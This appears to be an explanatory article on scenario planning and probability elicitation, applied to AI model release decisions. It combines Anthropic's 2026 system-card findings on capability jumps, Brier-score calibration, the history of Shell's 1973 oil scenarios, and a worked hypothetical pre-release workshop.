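# Scenario planning and structured elicitation of staff expectations before an AI release

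## Capability jumps, release decisions and what it means to be well calibrated

Scenario planning means preparing for an uncertain future by working out several short, internally consistent accounts of how events could unfold, rather than a single forecast. These scenarios carry no probabilities by themselves. The probabilities come from structured elicitation, in which people give their judgements by answering the same written questions, usually alone at first. An organiser keeps the answers so that people can later check them against what happened.

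Both methods suit the weeks before an AI developer releases a new model. By then, staff have used the model and disagree about how much more capable it is than the last one and what people will do with it. They can turn their views into scenarios in a workshop, then put numbers on those scenarios in a questionnaire, so that whoever decides on the release sees where colleagues disagree and by how much. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from corporate strategy and research on expert judgement. AI developers have publicly described parts of the practice, including staff surveys. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 briefly mentions a tabletop exercise in biology testing.

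### From training run to release

A release decision is the choice to use a model internally, give it to selected partners, release it generally, delay it or withhold it. In practice, it involves a series of smaller decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the large language model Claude Mythos Preview, a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks, details one such series. Early signs in training suggested a very strong model, so Anthropic reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, a step it had never taken before. It opened an early version for internal use on 24 February and tested the model during that use. Evaluators scored several snapshots from different points in training, specialists probed the model for help with weapons, and outsiders tried it before release, including METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, and the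 research group Epoch AI. Anthropic published the card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and gave the model only to a small number of partners.

Subject-matter experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the papers go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who determines how the new model changes the company's standing assessment of catastrophic risk. This includes determining whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards or more analysis. The decision to release a model involves more than this policy. Anthropic noted that the policy did not require it to hold Mythos Preview back from general release.

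Release decisions differed for other models in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a single model that Anthropic released in two forms in June. Fable 5 is for everyone and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and has some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic has also trained two models, known publicly as Model 1 and Model 2, that it has no plans to release.

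### Measuring a jump

A capability jump is a rise in a model's abilities clearly larger than the earlier trend predicted. A trend needs a common scale, and models of different years sat different tests. Anthropic took its scale from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per model, and built an internal version called the AECI. The index rests on item response theory, a technique that estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every test together. In the standard form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

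1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because a model need not have taken every benchmark, Anthropic could place about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted its successive best models against time, picked a breakpoint, fitted one straight line before it and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models served as the breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The second increase is much larger because Claude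 Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the later line depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview itself.

Distance from the old trend line is a less sensitive measure. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. The distance also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of trend, compared with two or three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So anyone writing a forecast question about "a jump" has to specify the ability.

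A single model above the trendline could mean that the line shifted up once and progress then continued at the old pace, or that the line has become steeper, in which case the next model will be even further above the old one. For most of 2026 Anthropic favoured the first explanation. In June Mythos 5 scored 161.29 (95% interval 157.3 to 165.4) against 158.91 for the best snapshot of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic read this as the old trendline "simply shifted up" by Mythos Preview's earlier jump. In July Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus-class model to score above the trend. In its *System Card* (2026) for that model, Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive. By September Anthropic was describing the Mythos Preview jump as a one-time event.

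METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's index scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the figure at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it counted models that Anthropic had not yet released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thought a one-time jump was a defensible reading of the public models' scores, but an impossible one once the unreleased models were included. Also in November, Anthropic accepted in its card for Mythos 5.2 that a change of slope now described the scores better than a one-time jump, and estimated the new pace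 at 1.88 times the old one (1.62 to 2.28). thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the card at length.

Infobae lists METR's reservations about the index. It covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Old scores also change whenever Anthropic refits the index. Mythos 5's score, for example, fell from 161.29 in June to 159.46 in September. The cause of an acceleration can't be determined from the slope alone. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributed the bend at Mythos Preview to particular advances by human researchers, whereas METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration it saw by October to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty.

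### Why developers ask people

Developers would rather settle such questions with tests, and for a while they could. Anthropic used to give its models a set of AI research tasks and could convert the results into hours of skilled human work. A model that failed these tasks lacked abilities it would need to speed up AI research dramatically, so failure ruled out that danger. One task is to make a piece of low-level processor code run faster, and a 300-fold speedup counts as 40 hours of human effort. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. Among the tasks whose scores Anthropic still reported, it fell short on only one, which involves writing a compiler, scoring 77.2% against a threshold of 90%.

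Such tests are saturated, meaning that recent models score too high for the results to distinguish between them or rule anything out. Anthropic concluded that its research tasks no longer provided evidence that a model fell short of the threshold. It kept publishing the scores for comparison, but did not run the tasks at all for Mythos 5.1 in September. Saturation also makes Mythos Preview's score on the index less precise, because most of the index's benchmarks are below the model's level.

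That leaves trends, which Anthropic itself called noisy and backward-looking, and staff impressions, which it called inherently subjective. Its main reason for judging that Mythos Preview could not automate AI research was that employees had used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing senior staff. The Responsible Scaling Officer formed this qualitative judgement by talking to employees and observing research. The case for the preceding model was no firmer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic based its determination primarily on a survey of 16 staff members.

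thezvi is blunt about this way of working: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." The complaint is that outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. It is a fair one, and it applies to insiders as well, who can move the line in their own heads as results come in. One remedy is to have people write down what they expect before the results arrive, together with resolution criteria, the written rule by which someone will later judge each forecast true or false.

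AI testers also use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to show its abilities. This capability elicitation is mostly engineering. For its biology tests, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview search and research tools, rewrote the prompts after studying failures, used a version without the safeguards that make it refuse, and reported the highest score across versions. Such work can change the result substantially. On the code-speeding task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup with the standard software around it, just short of the mark for 8 hours of human work, and 427-fold with an experimental setup, far beyond the mark for 40 hours. Staff who have only seen a model in the weaker setup will probably expect too little of it, so questions about their expectations should specify the setup.

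### Calibration and the Brier score

A probability here is a person's degree of belief that a stated event will happen. A person is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in five of the events they give 20% should occur. A forecaster also needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

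The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. It is a proper scoring rule, so a person gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

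Suppose three employees answer the same 20 questions about coming releases, and 8 of the 20 events happen.

| Employee | Probabilities given | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40% on all twenty | 8 of 20 | 0.24 |
| Bram | 70% on ten, 10% on the other ten | 7 of 10, then 1 of 10 | 0.15 |
| Carla | 95% on Bram's first ten, 5% on the rest | 7 of 10, then 1 of 10 | 0.18 |

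Ada is perfectly calibrated, and nobody could use her answers to decide which events to prepare for. Bram is just as well calibrated and also separates the likely from the unlikely. Carla separates them exactly as well as Bram does but is overconfident, since only 70% of her near-certainties came true. The score splits neatly along these lines:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

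The uncertainty term depends only on how often the events happen, so it is the same for everyone, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Discrimination lowers Bram's and Carla's scores by 0.09 each, and overconfidence raises Carla's by 0.0325.

A single release reveals very little about whether staff are well calibrated. If an engineer gives a capability jump a 20% chance and it happens, the engineer may be badly calibrated, or this may be the one case in five. Ten such questions hardly help. If the engineer's "20%" events really happen 40% of the time, there is still about a one in six chance that two or fewer of the ten will happen and the engineer will look well calibrated. Outcomes for the same release are also correlated, because a model that turns out stronger than expected shifts many of them in the same direction. If the outcomes of twenty questions correlate with one another at 0.3, they carry about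 as much information as three independent ones (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3). A usable record therefore requires similar questions across several releases. At Anthropic's pace in 2026, with major cards in April, June, July and September and more in the autumn, a group could build one fairly quickly.

Such a record also depends on knowing what happened, which can take months to establish for capability jumps. A forecaster who said in April that the Mythos Preview jump was a one-time event would have been right by Anthropic's September assessment and wrong by its November one. The resolution criteria have to specify a date and a source, because otherwise the score will depend on when someone checks.

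Members of a group can disagree and still all be well calibrated. Ada and Bram gave different answers to every question and both were calibrated, but Bram knew more. When members disagree, the average of their forecasts also scores better than they do on average. Suppose three colleagues give an event probabilities of 10%, 40% and 70%, which average 40%. If the event happens, their individual scores are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.42, while the 40% forecast scores 0.36. If it does not happen, the figures are 0.22 and 0.16. The 40% forecast's score is lower, and so better, by 0.06 in both cases, and this gain always equals the variance of the individual answers. The best-informed person may still beat the averaged forecast, and averaging does not remove an error that all three share.

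The average alone would still leave out information the decision-maker needs. Three colleagues who all say 40% have the same average as the three who say 10%, 40% and 70%, but the spread (the range and shape of the individual answers) is different. The colleague who said 70% may have seen the model do something the others haven't, and the decision-maker can ask what it was.

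## Scenario planning from RAND to Royal Dutch Shell

An employee who estimates a 70% chance of a capability jump when colleagues estimate 10% can usually justify the number only by describing how events might unfold. Scenario planning grew out of such descriptions, first of nuclear war and then of the oil market. Its reputation in business comes mainly from Royal Dutch Shell's preparation for the 1973 oil price shock. Former Shell staff and historians still disagree about what the company foresaw.

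### Kahn, Berger and Shell's first planners

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the American defence research institute RAND, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future* (strategy+business, 2003) reports that Kahn knew people in the film business near RAND's California offices, and that one of them, Leo Rosten, suggested the name "scenarios". Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell its methods to corporations. Shell was an early client, according to Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022), a history based on company papers and British government archives.

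A similar practice arose in France, where the philosopher Gaston Berger called it *prospective*. According to Wilkinson and Kupers's *Living in the Futures* (2013), the American school came to assign a likelihood to each outcome, while the French school concentrated on what ought to happen. Shell's planners knew both schools but required only that a scenario be plausible.

Ted Newland and Pierre Wack shaped Shell's version of scenario planning. Newland, who had overseen the company's Nigerian operations, got a cubicle in the London headquarters in 1965 and vague instructions to think about the future. Wack, an economist, ran planning at Shell's French company. In 1967 both took part in a Hudson Institute exercise that looked ahead to the year 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) reconstructs it from Wack's archive. The exercise produced two main scenarios, one of free trade and harmony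 and one of protectionism and state control. In Shell's version of the second, oil supply depended on politics, and the big oil companies declined.

Shell introduced its official planning system, the Unified Planning Machinery, in 1965. It was a computerised six-year forecast that projected past growth into the future. Wack joined Newland in London in 1971 to develop an alternative.

### Why the first scenarios failed

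Wack described the next few years in two Harvard Business Review articles, "Uncharted Waters Ahead" and "Shooting the Rapids". They are the standard source on the method, but they are a retired planner's account of his own work, written twelve years after the event.

Wack (1985) begins *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* with a failed experiment in France. He took two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, and combined them into four futures. According to *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, no surviving notes record why he chose those two. Each future had its own obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted and the exercise did not help managers choose between them.

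The first London set of scenarios, in 1971, had the same defect. In one scenario, existing trends continued. In another, the producing countries tripled their tax on oil in 1975, when their price agreement with the oil companies came up for renegotiation in Tehran. In a third, economic growth halved, and in a fourth, coal and nuclear power displaced oil. The set covered a wide range and each scenario was consistent, but Shell's top managers could not use it.

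Wack did not attribute this to a fear of uncertainty, because the same managers routinely decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling that might find no oil. For those decisions, they had geological theory, records of similar rock formations and familiar ways to spread the risk. The scenarios gave them several possible outcomes but no similar basis for reasoning about them.

Wack's remedy was to separate predetermined elements from true uncertainties. A predetermined element is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can say that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

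To find the equivalent in the oil market, the planners studied each exporting country's interests. Under all their scenarios, Iran's reserves would start to shrink after about five years, and from then on Iran would gain more by raising prices than by pumping more oil. Oil companies expected Saudi Arabia to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but the Saudi government could not usefully spend the income from that much oil and would do better to leave some in the ground. Wack concluded that no exporter had both ample reserves and an ample need for the money. Japan's demand was rising by about 20% a year, and American oil production had already peaked. A squeeze on supply was therefore predetermined, although its date, its size and the response of governments remained uncertain.

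### What Wack changed

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, supply fell short around the Tehran renegotiation of 1975, and the three versions differed in who dealt with the shortage: private companies, governments or nobody. In the B family, there was enough oil. The planners did not believe the B scenarios, but built them to show managers what would have to happen for their usual assumptions to hold.

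One B scenario, which the team called "three miracles", listed what would have to be true for expansion to continue. Explorers would have to find huge reserves in every oil region at once. Producing countries would have to use up their only valuable resource to suit their customers. There would also have to be no war, accident or surge in demand, because there would be no spare capacity to absorb it. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough. If the regions were independent, the chance of even three all succeeding would be less than 3%.

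This got the attention of top management, which adopted scenario planning more widely and decided to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. The scenarios had much less effect lower in the company. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them over the following months. He concluded that the goal should be to change managers' mental model of their business, which guides their actions, rather than to produce a sound document. Scenarios that left that model unchanged would be "like water on a stone".

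In 1973 the team therefore made the disruption part of its surprise-free scenario, the one managers were meant to recognise as their own. It added two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early. It also told each part of the business what the change meant for it, warning exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions and refiners that they were about to enter a low-growth industry. Since nobody knew when the shock would come, the planners simulated it before, during and after an economic downturn. Wack reported that most managers accepted the message, and that the events of October 1973 soon convinced those who still had doubts. His account does not show how many the scenarios alone had persuaded by then.

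The method was openly persuasive. Newland told Wilkinson and Kupers, "You are trying to manipulate people into being open-minded." Turnbull, who is harsher, describes a retreat at a French monastery where Wack and Newland decided to frustrate senior executives for four or five days until they became receptive. Wack wanted managers in a decentralised company to share one picture of the future. That makes his approach a poor model for finding out what employees believe, because people who have been through it will tend to repeat the planners' view.

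### Did Shell foresee the oil shock?

In October 1973, after war broke out between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers cut supply and imposed an embargo. The price of oil roughly quadrupled. Shell's book on forty years of its scenarios (Shell, 2013) has a chapter titled "Shell's 1973 oil shock scenario success". Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) also write, in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, that the company's first global scenarios anticipated the shock. Two of the three worked for Shell as economists.

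The planning documents support a more modest claim. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, cites them by date and page. A Shell forecast of January 1971 did not allow for a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In the scenario book of January 1973, the highest price was $6.15, in the "Energy Crisis" scenario. Kleiner puts the actual price in 1975 at $13, more than twice that. Kleiner also says that during 1972 and early 1973 the planners warned of prices up to $10, but no scenario in the January 1973 book went that high. Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and had earlier told its chairman to expect $10 to $12, so he has some interest in showing that the scenario team guessed low, but the figures he cites come from Shell's own planning documents.

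The date of "the rapids", the method's most famous image, is also in doubt, a problem that a few dated, written forecasts would have prevented. Wack describes the 1973 scenarios as a river about to enter white water. Jefferson credits the term to a colleague, Gareth Price, and traces its introduction to a report of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Cornelius and colleagues also date it to 1974, but Andersson says work on the Rapids scenarios began in 1971.

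Shell's planners correctly identified the cause of the shock more than a year ahead, expected it about two years later than it came, and predicted far too low a price. They did better than the official forecast, but it is less clear that they did better than other oil companies. Andersson mentions a BP study that foresaw producing countries restricting supply, and Turnbull notes that other companies were also warning governments. Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the work and found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than its competitors.

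A company can also gain from acting on a warning that everyone has heard. *Case study: how Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) describes the clearest example, which comes from refining. Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refineries, reasoned that customers could replace heavy fuel oil with coal or gas but had no substitute for petrol. He proposed building extra plant to convert heavy products into light ones. This was extremely expensive and would pay off only if oil became expensive, and the scenarios gave him the argument he needed. When prices rose, the policy became very profitable.

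The same scenario work also lost Shell money. The 1971 scenario in which coal and nuclear power displaced oil encouraged the company to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear reactor business, in 1973. According to Jefferson, Shell eventually concluded that the reactor could not be built profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought Shell's share in 1981. Accounts of the method's success rarely compare this purchase with the refineries.

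Historians disagree about whether the scenarios affected Shell's strategy. Bretton Fosbrook argues that they belong more to business-school teaching than to business history, and that Wack's reputation owes much to later publicity, including Kleiner's journalism. Turnbull welcomes this correction but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company, and evidence in government archives that they influenced British energy policy. Andersson questions their purpose, arguing that Shell used them to promote a future in which markets and multinationals prospered over one of state control and decline. If she is right, Shell chose its scenarios partly for what it wanted others to believe, which is a risk for any company that writes scenarios about its own industry.

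Controlled comparisons might have settled some of this, but Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art of re-perceiving*, noted a lack of empirical research to follow up Wack's articles. Shell's later record is mixed. Cornelius and colleagues credit the scenarios of 1982 and 1984 with raising the possibility of the mid-1980s fall in oil prices, but concede that the team underestimated China's rise and the new scale of global terrorism. By 2013 Shell had produced 34 rounds of global scenarios and updates, most with two or more stories each, so some were bound to resemble what happened.

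### From Shell to the consultants

Arie de Geus, another senior Shell planner, turned Wack's experience into a general theory in "Planning as Learning", a 1988 article in the Harvard Business Review. He thought the plan mattered less than what managers learned while making it. The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* reports that he also studied companies between 200 and 700 years old and concluded that most had noticed signs of change and acted before a crisis developed. A study of survivors is weak evidence that noticing change early helps companies survive, since companies that failed may have noticed the same signs.

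Peter Schwartz, Wack's successor at Shell, took the method to a wider market. In 1988, according to Andersson, he founded the Global Business Network with Wack and Napier Collyns, another Shell planner. The network trained executives of the world's largest companies. Schwartz promoted the two-by-two matrix, in which a group picks two uncertainties and crosses them to get four scenarios. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, the matrix was never central at Shell, though many people now think of it as the Shell method. It closely resembles the French experiment that Wack had found useless for making decisions.

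At Shell's thirtieth-anniversary event in 2002, Collyns complained that companies had reduced scenario planning to a workshop of three or four days, after which they went back to business as usual. He said the original insights had come from years of research and repeated revision. The short workshops still produce stories, but they omit most of the work that separated what was predetermined from what was uncertain.

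### Scenarios without probabilities

Wack avoided probabilities for several reasons. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they were often right. People come to trust them while conditions are stable, and then they fail when conditions change. A probability can look just as authoritative as a forecast and rest on the same assumptions. Shell's managers also worked by consensus, and a story is easier to discuss than a forecast because nobody has to defend it. A manager who hears that a crisis has a 15% chance may plan only for the other 85%, while one who has to imagine running a refinery during the crisis may notice something that needs fixing.

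Managers still have to decide, and a decision implies a probability. Suppose a refinery upgrade costs $100 million and saves $400 million if oil prices soar and nothing otherwise. Building it pays on average only if the chance of a price shock is above 25%. A manager who cares about average returns and turns the project down is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody has mentioned a number. If the scenarios omit probabilities, that judgement stays in the manager's head, where colleagues can't question it and nobody can check it later.

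By the mid-1970s Shell's planners usually offered three scenarios, and managers took the middle one as the best guess. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of both of Wack's articles, adds that two scenarios, one optimistic and one pessimistic, tempt managers to average them. Wack's solution was a set with no middle scenario, made up of one surprise-free scenario and two that described quite different worlds. This makes averaging harder, but managers can still give more weight to the scenario they like. Kleiner describes working with an internet service provider at the height of the dot-com boom. The group wrote three scenarios of easy success and a fourth, "Gruel", in which investment dried up. He could not get his clients to pay attention to "Gruel", and the company did not survive.

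The planners also had probabilities in mind that they didn't state. Wack considered the A family the most likely outcome in 1972, and the "three miracles" scenario worked only because managers accepted that its assumptions were improbable. In 1974 the team published two long-term scenarios side by side, the optimistic "New Belle Epoque" and the gloomier "World of Internal Contradictions". Jefferson recalls that Wack and Newland took the optimistic one seriously, while most of their colleagues thought the other more realistic. Presenting the two scenarios without probabilities left out this disagreement, which an executive choosing investments would have wanted to know about.

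Wack's phantom scenarios suggest one way to choose without probabilities, which is to pick the option whose worst regret is smallest. In the refinery example, building the upgrade needlessly wastes $100 million, while failing to build it before a shock forgoes a net gain of $300 million, so building has the smaller worst regret. This holds however unlikely the shock is, as long as it is among the scenarios. Whoever chooses the scenarios therefore has to judge which shocks are likely enough to include.

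Wack's objections are strongest against a single official number issued before anyone has thought about how events might unfold. They are weaker once managers have worked through the scenarios. By then each person has a view of what is likely, and writing it down takes little effort.

### How a model release differs

Shell's method needed plenty of time. The five and fifteen years in the phantom scenarios were the typical times needed to bring an oil facility into service and to pay it off. Joseph Jaworski, who later led the scenario team, spent his first six months on more than 100 interviews with executives, each lasting three or four hours. Even with thirteen months to spare, Shell's 1972 scenarios had influenced only a minority of decision centres after several months. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after opening the model to internal use. A developer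 that starts when the model is ready for testing has time to collect its employees' views, but very little to change how they think.

The distinction between predetermined elements and uncertainties still applies on this timescale. Once training is complete, much of what a model can do is predetermined, even if nobody has yet found all of it. What users will build around the model and how quickly rivals will match it remain uncertain. The boundary is less sharp than in Wack's example of rain that has already fallen upstream, because what a model can do also depends on the setup around it.

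The largest difference is in who causes the shock. Shell could warn governments about an embargo and prepare its refineries, but it could not call the embargo off. An AI developer decides whether, when and to whom to release its model, so the likelihood of many scenarios depends on a decision it has yet to make. A 20% chance of serious misuse within three months could be a reasonable forecast for general release but far too high for release to a few partners. Employees therefore need to know which release they are forecasting, and may need to give a separate probability for each option. Only the forecast for the option the company chooses can later be checked. If employees expect serious misuse after a general release and the company restricts the model to partners because of their warning, nobody will find out whether they were right.

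## Running a scenario workshop before a release

A developer that plans to launch a model in six weeks can spare a day or two for a scenario workshop, which is about the length of the workshops in government guides. Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 6*, from a foresight manual for Canadian officials, describes a workshop that takes 1 to 1.5 days and uses four breakout rooms. The one in CISA's *Scenarios Workshop Introduction and Roadmap* (2023), from the American agency for cyber and infrastructure security, runs into a second day. Workshops this short leave no time for new research, so the scenarios depend on what the participants already know.

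A hypothetical developer's next model is due in six weeks. The developer tests its models on 20 software projects, each about a month's work for a skilled engineer. The last model finished three, and if the earlier trend holds, the new one will finish five or six. The tests are slow, so the new model has attempted only three projects so far, and it finished two. Some staff think this is a capability jump. Others point out that the testers began with the projects that were easiest to set up.

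### The decision and the people

The organiser starts by asking whoever will make the release decision which options are really open, and writes those options into one question about what to do on the planned date. A broader question, such as how the model will affect the software industry, tends to produce interesting scenarios that don't help the decision-maker choose between the options.

The organiser also has to find out what future the company already expects. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, call this the ghost scenario, the future that current plans take for granted, often without anyone having stated it. In their examples, Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions, while Unum, a British insurer, drew on executive interviews, strategy documents and board minutes, and chose two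 assumptions to explore. In the invented company, the organiser can infer the ghost scenario from the launch plan. The company has rented servers for steady growth and has one analyst looking for misuse, which makes sense only if the model is on trend and customers use it much as they used the last one.

Eight people take part: a researcher who trained the model, an engineer who runs the tests, an engineer who uses the model every day, a security specialist, the misuse analyst, a product manager, a manager of business customers and a policy adviser. A ninth person runs the session and gives no opinion. The executive who will decide on the release sets the question and reads the results but does not attend. Unlike Shell's workshops, this one is meant to find out what people think, and some of them would write what they thought the executive wanted to read if the executive were in the room.

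A poor choice of participants is hard to correct later. A group of eight researchers could say a lot about the model's abilities but would mostly be guessing about its users. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. They recommend scenario analysis to AI developers, but warn that its results depend largely on what the participants know. Unum also invited outsiders, including an executive who had recently worked for a close competitor. Inviting outsiders will be difficult for an AI developer with an unannounced model, though it could ask an outside tester who already has access.

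### Private notes before discussion

The eight participants read a two-page summary of the test results and then write alone for half an hour. Each answers two questions. What will this model turn out to do that the last one could not? What will people outside the company do with it in the first three months? The organiser collects and dates the answers before anyone speaks. These answers are the only record of what each person thought before hearing the others, so the executive should receive them along with the finished scenarios.

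The usual problem is vague notes, such as "adoption will be strong", which nobody can later show to be wrong. *Your name's AGI scenario*, a writing template from a 2024 workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI), addresses this well. It asks for a "genuine best guess" that is as specific as the writer can make it and isn't written to entertain or prove a point. It also says that any forecast this specific will be partly inaccurate, which makes it easier to commit to one.

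People may also disagree only because they have seen different things, so each note should mention the evidence behind it. In the example, the test engineer expects the model to be in line with the trend. The engineer who uses it every day expects far more, having given it a database migration on Monday and received the finished work on Thursday. The customer manager thinks new uses will take months to appear, because clients took a year to trust the last model with anything longer than an email. The misuse analyst expects them within days, because fraudsters needed only days last time.

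### Driving forces and two axes

The group then lists driving forces, the events or trends that will most affect the outcome. Koessler and Schuett suggest some for AI companies, including technical breakthroughs, the open release of rival models, regulation and relations between the United States and China. Several of these will hardly change in three months, so a group planning a single release does better to take its forces from the private notes. Each person in turn reads out one force, and the facilitator writes it on a card and merges duplicates. The eight participants end up with nine forces, including the model's ability on long projects, the speed at which users find new uses, a rival's launch date, the supply of chips and the strength of the company's safeguards.

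Some forces are predetermined for the period and belong in every scenario. The company's chip supply, for example, is fixed until the spring. For each of the others, the facilitator asks whether the group would choose a different release option if it went the other way. A rival's launch date matters a great deal to the sales team, but the eight would release the model in the same way whether the rival came first or second. They keep the two forces that could change the decision and on which the notes disagree most:

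- ability on month-long projects: on trend or far above it
- outside users find new uses: slowly or quickly

Two forces is a practical limit, since nine forces with two outcomes each would give 512 combinations. In a study of the longer-term risks of AI, Kilian and colleagues described the future with 14 variables, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. They had to survey experts and use a computer to reduce these to four.

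Wack's French experiment went wrong at this step, and Koessler and Schuett note that the technique offers no guidance on how to choose or combine the forces. The group can at least check that all four combinations are possible. A stronger model gives users more to discover, so the two axes are related. If they were perfectly correlated, two of the four scenarios could never happen, but here all four can. Customers may never try a month-long project, and outsiders may get more out of an ordinary model by building better software around it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

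The ends of each axis also need definitions. The group defines "far above" as finishing at least 12 of the 20 projects. "Quickly" means that a use found in none of the eight notes accounts for 5% of activity within a month of general release. A model that finishes nine projects fits neither end of the first axis. The matrix omits such middle cases, which is one reason to follow it with numerical estimates.

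### Four scenarios

In its guide to the two-axis method, the arts and research network FoAM has all participants agree on an outline of each story before small groups or volunteers write it out. In the example, the eight participants spend an hour on outlines, then split into pairs, and each pair writes one scenario of no more than a page. All the scenarios begin with general release on the planned date and end three months later, so that they differ only along the two axes.

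The "Ordinary Upgrade" scenario combines a model on trend with slow discovery. The model finishes six projects. Customers switch to it within weeks, give it the same work as before, and make fewer corrections. The misuse analyst sees more attempted fraud but no new kinds.

In "Clever Users", the model also finishes six projects in the company's tests. Eleven days after launch, two students publish a free program that runs 40 copies of the model at once and has them check each other's work. The model finishes 13 projects when run this way. Small firms use the program to build products they could never have afforded, and a criminal group uses it to attempt hundreds of break-ins a day. The company's safeguards examine one conversation at a time and miss most of the attempts.

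"Hidden Strength" begins with 14 finished projects. Customers keep giving the model tasks of an hour or two because they can't check a month of its work. The company's researchers can, and they soon give it whole projects, which brings the next model forward by two months. To outsiders, the model looks like an ordinary upgrade until someone tries a bigger task.

The last pair writes "Rush", in which the model finishes 14 projects and customers find out in the first week. A hospital group clears a two-year backlog of software repairs. Attackers find flaws faster than software makers can fix them. The company restricts access in the fifth week, when thousands of businesses already depend on the model.

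Groups often make one scenario dull and another catastrophic, so readers decide which to take seriously before thinking about either. Making the scenarios equally long helps, as does including in each one something the company would welcome and something it would not. Even then, vivid details can make a scenario seem more likely than it is.

### Signposts and release options

Next, each pair names signposts, which are observable events that would show its scenario coming true. The pair also says which release option it would choose if it knew this scenario was coming.

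| Scenario | Signpost before launch | Signpost after launch | Release option it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Upgrade | At most 7 projects finished, even with an outside tester's own software | Customers' ten commonest uses stay the same | General release on the planned date |
| Clever Users | At most 7 finished in the company's setup, 12 or more in an outside tester's | A free program that runs many copies at once gains 10,000 users in a month | Selected partners for four weeks, then general release |
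| Hidden Strength | 12 or more finished, while trial customers stay with short tasks | Few customers try tasks longer than a day | Delay until staff have retested the safeguards, with tighter control of internal use |
| Rush | 12 or more finished, and trial customers move to longer tasks within days | Tasks longer than a day reach 10% of use in a month | Selected partners only, chosen from software makers and security teams |

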